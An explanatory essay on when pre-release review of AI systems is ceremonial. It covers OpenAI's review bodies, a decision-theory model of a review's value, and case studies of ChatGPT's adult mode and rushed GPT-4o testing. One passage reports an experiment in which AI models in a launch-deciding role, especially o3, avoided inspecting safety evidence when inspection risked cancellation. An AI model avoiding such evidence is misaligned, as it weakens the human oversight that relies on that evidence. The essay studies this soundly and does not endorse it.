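# When review of AI systems is ceremonial: boards whose decision is made before they meet

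## Who reviews AI systems before release, and what power they have

Companies that develop AI systems, and public bodies that adopt them, often ask a group of reviewers to examine a system before it goes into use. The reviewers look at test results and other evidence of the system's abilities and potential harms, then advise on the release or decide it. For example, a committee of OpenAI's board of directors reviewed the safety test results for an early version of the o1 model, released in September 2024, and the criteria OpenAI had used to judge it fit for launch. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes this review and the committee's authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. It doesn't mention any change to o1 that the committee asked for.

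From that record, outsiders can tell that a committee reviewed o1 and that OpenAI released it, but not whether the review was a real check. It was one if OpenAI would have held the model back had the tests come out badly, even though the review didn't change the outcome this time. If OpenAI would have launched anyway, the committee's work could not have made a difference.

### Terms

A *review board* is any group that examines an AI system and advises or decides on its release or use, whatever its official name. The *release decision* is the choice to launch, adopt, delay, restrict or abandon the system. This definition is deliberately broad, so a board that gets a launch postponed by a month or limited to adult users has changed the release decision even though the product still ships.

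A review is *ceremonial* if no finding it could plausibly produce would change the decision, its conditions or its timing. Because this depends on what would have happened under other findings, a long run of approvals does not prove that a review is ceremonial (staff may be sending the board only sound proposals). Nor does the term imply laziness or bad faith among the members, who may read every page and argue for hours. The definition includes "plausibly" because almost any company would stop for a sufficiently terrible discovery, but that willingness matters little if the board has neither the tests nor the expertise to make one.

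The person deciding whether to release a system has a *predisposition* if they lean towards one outcome but would change it for good reason. *Predetermination* means that they settled the outcome before the review and would not change it whatever the review found. A chief executive who wants a spring launch is predisposed if they would postpone it after testers showed that the safeguards fail, and has predetermined the decision if they would launch regardless. The executive may talk in exactly the same way in either case until testers report a problem.

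*Foreknowledge* means that the board's members know, or believe they know, which decision is expected of them before they deliberate. It often accompanies predetermination, but either can occur alone. Members may take a public launch date as final when the chief executive would still be willing to change it. Or the chief executive may have made a final decision and told nobody, so the board deliberates in good faith but cannot affect the result. Where the board has the final say, its own members can predetermine the result.

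### Where the idea of ceremonial procedure comes from

*Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, is the classic account of formal structure as "myth and ceremony". Organisations adopt many offices and procedures, it argues, because the surrounding society regards them as the proper way to run things. Adopting them brings legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not the work improves. But the approved procedures often get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations cope by "decoupling", which means keeping the formal structure in public view while daily work proceeds independently of it. Organisations also avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and people inside and outside take one another's competence on trust.

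The theory explains how a ceremonial review board could last for years without anyone planning a deception. The company gains from having the board, and nobody gains much from checking whether it matters. But the theory gives no reason to think that any particular board is ceremonial, and a board founded for appearances can later acquire real powers.

"Ethics washing" is a more recent and more accusatory term for a similar idea, applied to technology companies. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses it for companies whose published ethics principles are mainly a public relations tool, and critics have made the same charge about ethics boards. The charge concerns a company's motive, whereas "ceremonial" describes a board's effect. A sincere founder may create a board that hears of every product too late to influence it, and people appointed for cynical reasons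 may turn out to be hard to ignore. Evidence about why a company set up its board therefore doesn't settle whether the board's review is ceremonial.

### Advisory, recommending and binding boards

The clearest difference between boards is what happens when they object. An *advisory board* gives opinions that the recipients don't have to answer. A *recommending board* makes recommendations that the decision-maker has to accept or reject. A *binding board* can block the release. OpenAI has a body of each kind.

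| | Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Advisory | Recommending | Binding |
| Who supplies the material | OpenAI's teams, in check-ins and meetings | OpenAI staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | Company leadership, in briefings |
| Who sits | Outside specialists, mostly in mental health and child development | OpenAI leaders whom the chief executive or a delegate appoints | Directors of the nonprofit that controls the company |
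| Who takes the release decision | OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or a delegate, unless the committee steps in |
| Who can reverse it | Nobody on the council | The board of directors | The committee, which can halt a release |

The advisory body is the youngest. In OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company lists six members, most of them academic researchers on mental health, child development or human-computer interaction. Their task is to advise, to pose questions and to help define healthy interaction with AI. OpenAI adds that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". Its own example of the experts' influence is the introduction of parental controls in ChatGPT. Individual members, whom the company was already consulting informally before it formed the council, helped to choose which controls to build first and how to notify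 parents of a teenager in distress, and their comments shaped the tone of the messages. That is real influence over a product, but all of it concerns how to build something that OpenAI had decided to build. The announcement provides for regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and it names no point at which a product must go before the council prior to launch. (This is the council that later came into conflict with the company over a planned "adult mode".)

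OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, or SAG, is much closer to the release decision. Its rules are in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each release within the policy's scope, the group reviews reports on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. It can then declare itself confident in the safeguards and recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release. The policy does not list an outright recommendation against release as an option, though demanding safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build would have much the same effect. The group must also strive to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive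 as possible" while still reducing the risk.

Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then approves or rejects the recommendation. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms and may reappoint members. Two further provisions weaken the group's position. Leadership may accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards, and it may decide without the group's participation, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule is apparently meant to stop the group from blocking a launch by never finishing its work. But it also means that leadership has no duty to answer the group when it goes ahead alone, and that duty is what separates a recommending board from an advisory one. Some visibility remains, because OpenAI undertakes to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a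 summary. Capability thresholds fixed in advance also limit what leadership may approve.

This chain has changed little since the first version of the policy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* reported that a "preparedness" team tested the models and reported monthly to the advisory group, the group made recommendations, leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The current text dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal duties, refers to it for the details of deployment governance. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that another version is coming, but the company was still using the existing thresholds in September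 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the highest level, "Critical", for the first time.

It is less certain who now prepares the file. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, who prepares the file matters for the group's independence, because a board can react only to what the file contains. The people who write the file, the board members and the person who decides all work for the same company. The group may seek outside expert opinion on the evidence but is not required to.

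### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee started with little power. When OpenAI (2024) announced it, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who headed the leadership that made release decisions. By September 2024 Altman was no longer a member, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair. The committee and the full board together then had authority to delay a launch.

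The committee's present powers come from a negotiation with public officials. OpenAI is a nonprofit that controls a for-profit company, and in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to a restructuring of that company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Delaware obtained in return. Under them, the committee remains part of the nonprofit and can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". It can therefore stop a model that satisfies every rule in the Preparedness Framework. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board, but may attend all of its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive. The commitments do not bar the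 other members from that board. They require only that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, hold no seat on it.

Even opponents of the restructuring accept that the power to halt is substantial. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original plan, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome is contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal. It counts the nonprofit's power to halt a release among the gains. A year later, Christiano joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he advised outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that they can verify.

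A board with binding power may have to approve each release before it ships, or it may only be able to block releases that would otherwise go ahead. The Delaware commitments describe the second arrangement, so a release proceeds if the committee does nothing. To stop one, the committee has to hear of it in time and intervene against a schedule that other people have set. Its information comes largely from leadership, which briefs it on major releases, although it can also demand reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before it reaches the public. But it says the company's determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the committee. This is weaker than the Preparedness Framework, under which the SAG reviews every deployment in scope. The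 difference could be loose wording in a blog post, but if it is deliberate, some decisions could pass without either body reviewing them.

A halted release also doesn't show that a board halted it. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers and mentions neither the SAG nor the committee. Staff and executives can stop a launch on their own, so a board should get credit only for outcomes that would not have happened without it.

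### Other companies, and the choices behind a board's design

OpenAI's arrangements are unusually well documented. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier surveyed those of other companies as of 2023, though some of their examples have since lapsed. At that time, Microsoft had an advisory committee, AETHER, which advised its leadership on AI. Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI mentioned alongside the Preparedness Framework in its update for the UK AI Safety Summit. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an Institutional Review Committee that oversaw its human rights policy and played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. This committee is the closest parallel to the SAG because it was an institutional body involved in a particular release. Meta's Oversight Board made binding decisions, but about content on Facebook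 and Instagram, so it was no precedent for a veto over an AI system.

Schuett and colleagues reduce the design of such a board to five choices:

- what responsibilities it has, which may include overseeing releases, supporting risk assessments, advising the directors or receiving whistleblowers;
- what its legal structure is, inside the company or as a separate entity under contract;
- who sits on it;
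- how it makes decisions, and whether they bind the company;
- what resources it has.

They consider the release decision one of the most important points at which a board could reduce risk, and they expect the board's effect to depend on expertise, resources and binding power together. A veto is of little use to part-time members who cannot assess the evidence. They also say a board could make matters worse. If other teams count on it to catch problems, those teams may test less thoroughly, which is dangerous when the board has time only for a quick check.

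Their survey includes two boards that failed. Google closed an external advisory council one week after announcing it, amid protests over some of the people it had appointed. Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had an ethics board for policing technology that lasted three years. In 2022, nine of its eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, according to Schuett and colleagues. Timing is not among the five headings, but Axon's case shows why it should be, since the company announced its plan before asking for the view of an established board with a remit.

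## When a review can still change the decision: a worked model

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers an exact test of whether a review could matter. Information is worth the difference between how well someone can expect to do by choosing after learning it and by choosing without it. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) sets out the idea with the example of a construction company that is about to bid for a contract and could find out the lowest rival bid. The company can profit from that figure while it can still change its own bid, but once it has submitted the bid, the figure is worth nothing for that contract.

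Free information never harms a decision-maker acting alone, because they can ignore it. Its value is zero if they would make the same choice whatever they learned. This is a standard result, taught in courses such as *ECE 307*, on engineering decisions, at the University of Illinois. A review is ceremonial when its findings have no value, in this sense, for the release decision.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove a version of this result for companies that evaluate AI systems already in use. If engineers cannot make repairs, or follow a repair schedule fixed in advance, evaluation does not change the expected losses from failures, and the company is worse off by the price of the evaluation. Evaluation also has no value if repairs cost nothing and engineers fix every fault anyway. By the same logic, a company that halted every launch, or none, would gain nothing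 from its reviewers.

Zhang and Esposito do not estimate this value, but their data show how hard it is to check from a company's records. They studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, the firm had people score recordings of the interviews about once a fortnight and changed the live system's behaviour three times. On a test version, average weekly ratings fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June. Engineers withdrew one of their changes during that decline, but no entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding, and the records don't show whether the ratings or the engineers' own tests prompted this.

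### A launch decision in numbers

An imaginary company makes the test easier to apply. Launching a safe system is worth 100, launching an unsafe one costs 400, and not launching is worth 0, counting everybody's gains and losses. One system in ten is unsafe. Reviewers flag 80% of the unsafe systems and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. Over 1,000 systems, this gives:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Value of launching them all |
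|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 80 | 9,000 − 32,000 = −23,000 |
| Not flagged | 810 | 20 | 81,000 − 8,000 = 73,000 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 90,000 − 40,000 = 50,000 |

Launching every system without a review yields 50 per system. Halting every flagged system blocks 90 safe systems and 80 unsafe ones, which raises the yield to 73, so the review is worth 23 per system. A perfect review, which flagged every unsafe system and no safe ones, would raise the yield to 90 and be worth 40.

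Launching is worthwhile as long as the chance that a system is unsafe stays below 20%, where the expected gain and the expected loss are both 80. Before the review the chance is 10%. A flag changes the decision because it raises the chance to 80 in 170, or 47%. A clean result lowers it to about 2%, so launching is still worthwhile.

Some reviews fail this test without anyone behaving badly. If only 1% of systems were unsafe, a flag would raise a system's chance of being unsafe to about 7%, and the company would be right to launch anyway. A review can also fail because it misses too much. If reviewers caught only 20% of the unsafe systems, with the same rate of false alarms, a flag would raise the chance from 10% to 18%, still below the limit. So a company that launches despite a flag may not have made its decision in advance, since a stronger finding might have stopped the launch.

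### Knowing the expected decision

Foreknowledge and predetermination can each occur without the other, so four combinations are possible. In each case below, the reviewers have flagged a system.

| | The chief executive would halt a flagged system | The chief executive would launch it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Members don't know what is expected** | Nobody has mentioned a date. The chief executive reads the finding and halts the launch. Value: 23 | The chief executive has privately promised the launch to an investor. Members debate freely and the system ships. Value: 0 |
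| **Members know what is expected** | The company has announced a May launch and members expect approval. They object anyway, and the chief executive cancels. Value: 23 | Members have heard that the launch will go ahead whatever they find. They object, and it does. Value: 0 |

The value differs only between the columns. Foreknowledge can still do damage by changing how members judge the evidence. If the board in the bottom left looked less carefully and caught only half of the unsafe systems, with the same number of false alarms, its review would still be worth 11 because the decision was open.

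### The cost of stopping

Now suppose the company has announced the launch, or signed contracts that depend on it, so that halting costs C. Reviewers flag 17% of systems, so halting those costs an average of 0.17C per system reviewed, and the value of the review falls to 23 − 0.17C. At C = 100, which equals the whole gain from a safe launch, the review is still worth 6. Its value reaches zero at about C = 135. Above that, the company does better to launch a flagged system, even though it knows the system has a 47% chance of being unsafe. C includes only the losses that halting would add, so money that is gone whether or not the launch goes ahead doesn't count.

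Competition can raise C even if the company has announced nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, faces a similar problem because it often has to decide when the evidence is still thin. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies*, propose that it ask whether approval would commit significant irrecoverable costs. If so, NICE may do better to allow the treatment only within research, or even to reject it, although it looks cost-effective on average. They also note that NICE cannot credibly threaten to withdraw approval from a treatment just because nobody has done the research it recommended. The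 irrecoverable costs in their analysis fall on the health system, whereas an AI developer's C is partly its own lost revenue, but in both cases stopping is cheapest before the commitment.

A company can also have its reviewers consider an earlier decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses the example of a company, RobotCorp, and replaces the question of whether to deploy with whether to keep funding the safety controls and evidence that deployment would require. A decision to halt at that stage is reversible, so C is small, but the reviewers have less finished work to examine.

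A decision-maker may prefer not to look for problems that could disrupt their plans. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested this with AI models in the role of the person deciding whether to launch. In one set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected the safety evidence when doing so was free and had no consequences. When inspection brought a duty to fix any problem and a possible delay or cancellation, OpenAI's o3 inspected in 40% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90%, while the other two still always inspected. With the duty kept but the threat of cancellation removed, the rates rose to 86% and 96%, so the threat deterred o3 much more than the extra work did. These were language models responding to written scenarios, many of which Tafveez chose because the models had seldom inspected the evidence in them before, so the figures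 don't measure how often executives avoid a review.

### Authority

So far the company has acted on every flag that made halting worthwhile. Suppose instead that the chief executive follows an objection only with probability q. Ignoring it gives the same result as having no review, so the value of the review becomes q × (23 − 0.17C). With no cancellation cost and q = 0.5, the review is worth 11.5. This assumes that the chief executive ignores objections at random. One who mostly overruled false alarms would lose less of the review's value, and might do better than one who followed every objection.

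*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally. This correctly measures the value of the reviewers' evidence, but it overstates the value of a board whose advice the company often disregards. In *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information*, Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2008) distinguish the value information would have if people always acted on it from the value it has given how they actually respond. For orlistat, an obesity drug, they estimated that perfect information would be worth £24 per treatment decision if doctors always followed it. The "realizable" value was zero on the assumption that new information alone would not change what doctors did.

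Fenwick and colleagues' clearest case is the removal of healthy wisdom teeth. NICE had advised against it, and there was little doubt that the advice was right, but about 80% of eligible patients were still having the operation. They valued further research at about nothing and full compliance at £5.7 million, but NICE had no power to enforce its guidance. Similarly, a company with a low q gains little by giving its advisory board better tests. The comparison is limited because researchers can observe compliance across thousands of patients, while outsiders can rarely estimate q from a handful of launches by one chief executive.

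### Who bears the harm

So far the company has also counted all of the harm as its own, but in reality much of it falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer doesn't. Let s be the share of the harm that the developer bears, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own operations.

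For each system reviewed, launching the flagged ones brings the developer a gain of 9 from the safe ones and a loss of 32s from the unsafe ones. Halting them costs 0.17C, so the developer halts only when 32s exceeds 9 + 0.17C. If it bears a quarter of the harm (s = 0.25), its loss is 8 and it launches every time, even when C = 0. It then has no reason of its own to act on a flag, even if it respects its reviewers, believes their findings and has nothing to lose by cancelling. As a result, everyone together loses 23 per system reviewed.

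People could hardly foresee this from the reviewers' standing with the company. With C = 0 and s = 0.29, the developer halts every flagged system and the review is worth its full 23. At s = 0.28, the developer launches them all. Even a developer that halts undervalues the review. At s = 0.5, the review is worth only 7 to the developer, which would refuse to pay 10 for it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) likewise finds, in a broader economic model, that firms adopt a risky technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it causes. For simplicity, the example here assumes that the developer collects the whole benefit of a safe launch. If users enjoyed part of it, the developer would gain less from launching and would halt at a lower s.

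### Degrees of ceremony

The table compares these cases. The developer would rather halt a system once the probability that it is unsafe passes the threshold in the second column. The last column shows the review's combined value to everyone.

| Case | Halts if the chance of being unsafe exceeds | Flagged systems (47% unsafe) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 20% | Halted | 23 |
| C = 50 | 30% | Halted | 14.5 |
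| C = 150 | 50% | Launched | 0 |
| q = 0.5 | 20% | Half of them halted | 11.5 |
| s = 0.5 | 33% | Halted | 23 |
| s = 0.25 | 50% | Launched | 0 |
| C = 50 and s = 0.5 | 50% | Launched | 0 |

Ceremony is therefore a matter of degree. Some reviews cannot affect the decision at all, and many others could affect it less than the quality of their evidence deserves. This has three separate causes: the cost of stopping, the board's lack of authority, and harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker. These causes can also combine. In the last row, the developer launches when it faces two obstacles together, although it would be willing to halt if it faced either one alone.

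Removing one cause may leave the others in place. A board with a veto no longer depends on the chief executive's q, but the outcome depends on what its members stand to lose. If they are executives whose pay rises with the launch, they may weigh C and s exactly as the company does.

A zero in the table also applies only to the findings these reviewers can produce. Suppose they could mark flags as severe, and did so for half of the flagged unsafe systems and a tenth of the flagged safe ones. A system with a severe flag would then have an 82% chance of being unsafe. A developer with s = 0.25, which ignored every ordinary flag, would halt on a severe one. Better evidence can therefore restore some of a board's influence even if the company's incentives stay the same.

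### Changing the conditions instead of the answer

So far the company could only launch or halt a system, but a board may also get a product restricted or postponed. Suppose the company can release a flagged system to vetted customers only, which halves the benefit, cuts the harm by three quarters and triggers no cancellation cost. Restricted release of the flagged systems loses 3.5 per system reviewed, compared with 23 for a full launch. At C = 150, where halting is too expensive, the company would choose the restricted release and the review would be worth 19.5.

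The developer with s = 0.25 and no cancellation cost would also choose restriction, because by its own reckoning restricting the flagged systems is worth 2.5, launching them fully is worth 1 and halting them is worth 0. In both cases every system ships, so anyone who counted only refusals would conclude that the board did nothing. A postponement can work in the same way if engineers use the time to repair the fault and the repair adds more value than the delay takes away.

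### What the model leaves out

The calculation leaves out legitimacy. A review that changes nothing may still win over customers and regulators, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict. That helps the company, but it may harm the public if people trust the product more because of a review that could not have stopped it.

The model also leaves out learning, since it ends with a single launch. A finding that comes too late to stop one system may improve the next, or lead to a repair after release. The chance to learn more can also be a reason to wait. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where society learns about the risks over time, it is best to adopt the technology gradually. Claxton and colleagues add that in medicine, approval can itself stop new evidence from being gathered, because manufacturers have less reason to run trials and doctors come to regard randomised ones as unethical. Daily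 use of a released AI system, by contrast, produces new evidence about it, though some of that evidence is harm already done.

The model also keeps the share of unsafe systems and the reviewers' detection rate constant, although people change their behaviour when a board exists. Members may raise fewer flags if they expect the company to ignore them. Staff may submit sounder proposals because they expect scrutiny or, as Schuett and colleagues warned, test less thoroughly. If weaker testing raised the unsafe share from 10% to 25%, the company would end up with 47.5 per system, less than the 50 it would have had with no board, even if it halted everything the reviewers flagged. The rule that free information does no harm holds only for one decision-maker acting alone. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) shows that extra information can leave some parties worse off when several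 react to one another.

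## How a launch is settled before the board meets

In the worked model, the cost of stopping a launch was a single figure, C, and the review became worthless once C passed about 135. In a company, this cost usually builds up gradually, through steps staff would call planning or marketing rather than a decision to release.

A public announcement is often the first step in settling a launch. Until then, a company that drops a product loses only what the product might have earned. Afterwards it must also explain itself to customers, journalists and investors. Board members learn from the news which answer the company expects, and they have to ask whether the company should go back on its word instead of whether the product is a good idea. They may still influence how the company builds it, and a launch with no announced date is fairly easy to delay.

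Fixing the date also makes delay harder, because a board that wants another month of tests has to ask for a postponement that everybody will notice. If engineers finish three weeks late and the date doesn't move, the lost weeks tend to come out of testing, because testing comes last. A fixed date therefore raises C and reduces the reviewers' chance of catching a fault.

Contracts mean that people outside the company have also made plans around the launch. Board members may never see the terms, and then they can't tell what their objection would cost. OpenAI's video app Sora is a rare case where such a cost became visible, although the app was already in use when OpenAI closed it in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the closure ended a three-year licensing agreement with Disney, along with Disney's plan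 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands. So even a very large contract doesn't make stopping impossible. Computing capacity reserved for a launch adds to C only if the company can't use it for something else. Closing Sora freed valuable capacity, because the app used so much computing power for the revenue it brought in.

How much a rival's release adds to C depends on its timing. A week's delay matters little in a quiet month and a lot if a competitor is about to launch. The rival's release also lets executives argue that the harm will happen anyway through the competitor's product. Board members who know little about that product will find this argument hard to answer.

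In the last step, a leader commits personally to the launch. When a chief executive has personally promised a product, cancelling it may embarrass them even if the company would benefit. Board members who object are then contradicting a particular person, possibly the one who appointed them. Courts face a similar problem when public officials promise a result before a hearing.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

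In October 2025, OpenAI took several of these steps within a day. It was planning a setting, later known as adult mode, in which ChatGPT would write erotica for adults. On 14 October the company introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which had met in person the week before. OpenAI did not mention erotica in the announcement. Hours later Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults.

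The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Altman gave his employees no warning of the promise. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, adds that it surprised many executives. He quotes Altman's explanation that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax its restrictions. The new council had relevant expertise on whether that was true.

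OpenAI intended to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* that Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo that month and told teams to focus on the core of ChatGPT until the first quarter of 2026. In January the company introduced age prediction worldwide, which adult mode depended on and which estimates from a user's behaviour whether they are under 18.

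Also in January, OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, and the members objected unanimously. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* counts eight members, two more than OpenAI's announcement lists. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to reach the erotic chats. One member pointed to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. The company had reportedly already told the council that it planned to proceed despite these concerns. It isn't clear whether members heard this before or during the January briefing.

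In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch without naming a new date. A spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users and that "getting the experience right will take more time". In mid-March, according to Tangermann, the Journal still expected a launch in about a month. But on 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely, and the company confirmed this the next day. OpenAI explained, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), that it wanted long-term research into the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment before making any decision.

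By early September, OpenAI had still not released the feature or set a launch date, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

### What caused the delay

OpenAI missed its December target for adult mode before the council objected in January, and it was apparently still preparing to launch two months after the objection, so the objection alone doesn't explain why the company stopped. It may have contributed to the final decision, since the research OpenAI now wants concerns emotional attachment, one of the council's two main worries. But employees had raised the same worry, according to the Journal, warning of compulsive use and of users withdrawing from real relationships. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths,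 and in the week it shelved adult mode it listed them for investors among the main risks to its business.

Age prediction was also a serious obstacle. At one point the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. If ChatGPT has 100 million users under 18 each week, as the Journal reported, that is 12 million people, though many of them would never have asked for erotica. The Next Web later reported an error rate of roughly 10%, but described it as the share of all users misjudged, so the two figures don't show that the system improved. OpenAI said the system's performance was in line with industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that engineers found hard to filter out.

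There is also good evidence that OpenAI's priorities explain the decision. The company closed Sora in the same week, and Thubron notes in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that it gave the same reason for both decisions. Investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with little upside, and The Next Web suggests that this may have been the decisive objection. However, a company facing lawsuits has an obvious motive to cite priorities rather than danger.

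Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether adult mode would have launched if the council had approved it and everything else had stayed the same. The pressures came at the same time, and most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who spoke to two newspapers. Even full minutes might not answer the question, because executives may not know which of several reasons persuaded them.

The retreat shows that the public promise was less binding than it looked in October, but not that the January review was a real check. If the company had told the council that it would go ahead regardless, the outcome was settled before that review, though it could still change later for reasons that had nothing to do with the members.

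Employees who oppose a launch might also risk their jobs. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against adult mode and later lost her job. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her opposition and concerned an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies. Outside advisers depend less on the company for their careers, but they also have less access to what happens inside it.

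### GPT-4o and a week of testing

The earlier launch of GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, shows how a fixed date affects the evidence. GPT-4o was a new model for ChatGPT that handled text, images and sound, and its launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The main account, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, relies on three unnamed people familiar with the matter and an unnamed representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests.

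OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. In April, the representative saw that time would be short and agreed on a "fallback plan" with executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the evaluations and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

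Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party. The testers then fitted the evaluations into one week. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. The representative replied that a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She added that the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

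The party, now the best-known detail, is weaker evidence than it seems. Under the fallback plan, a bad result would have changed which version the company launched, and the guests could have celebrated that version the same evening. The plan was a sensible way to keep C low, because executives lose less by rejecting a model when they have a substitute ready. OpenAI also held back some multimedia features for further safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that the voice function moved to the autumn. This restricted the release, although it is unclear from either account whether the advisory group had asked for it.

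The warning to the advisory group is more troubling. The fallback plan covered a clearly alarming test result, but not an ambiguous one, or a group that needed longer to understand what it had received. Completing a set of tests in a week also doesn't mean anybody had time to think about the results. Employees expected the model to pass, and perhaps a longer review would have ended the same way.

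Competition with Google may explain why the launch took place in May. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman, and Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* summarises the complaint. The complaint alleges that the company moved the launch forward to the day before Google released an updated model, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time. These are one side's claims, but people were certainly thinking about competition. In 2024 an analyst told TechTarget that OpenAI was starting to "play catchup to Google" for the first time. If the complaint is right, Google's release date determined how long the Safety Advisory Group had to read its file.

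### Shorter tests in 2025

A year later, in April 2025, the Financial Times similarly reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its most powerful models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relays that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. They had under a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release, according to TechBriefly (2025). One person testing o3 said that the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important.

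Testers found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months, so a week-long review would have missed them unless the testers had already known where to look. By 2025 testers knew more about what to look for, and OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. A computer can run in an afternoon what once took people weeks. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the capabilities that took two months to find were presumably ones nobody had anticipated.

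The number of days is therefore a crude measure. It leaves out how many people were testing, what tools they had, and whether they examined the version the company released. Short tests also don't prove that the company will ignore the findings, and OpenAI has since held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. But a tester who gets less than a week will usually have less to report to a board.

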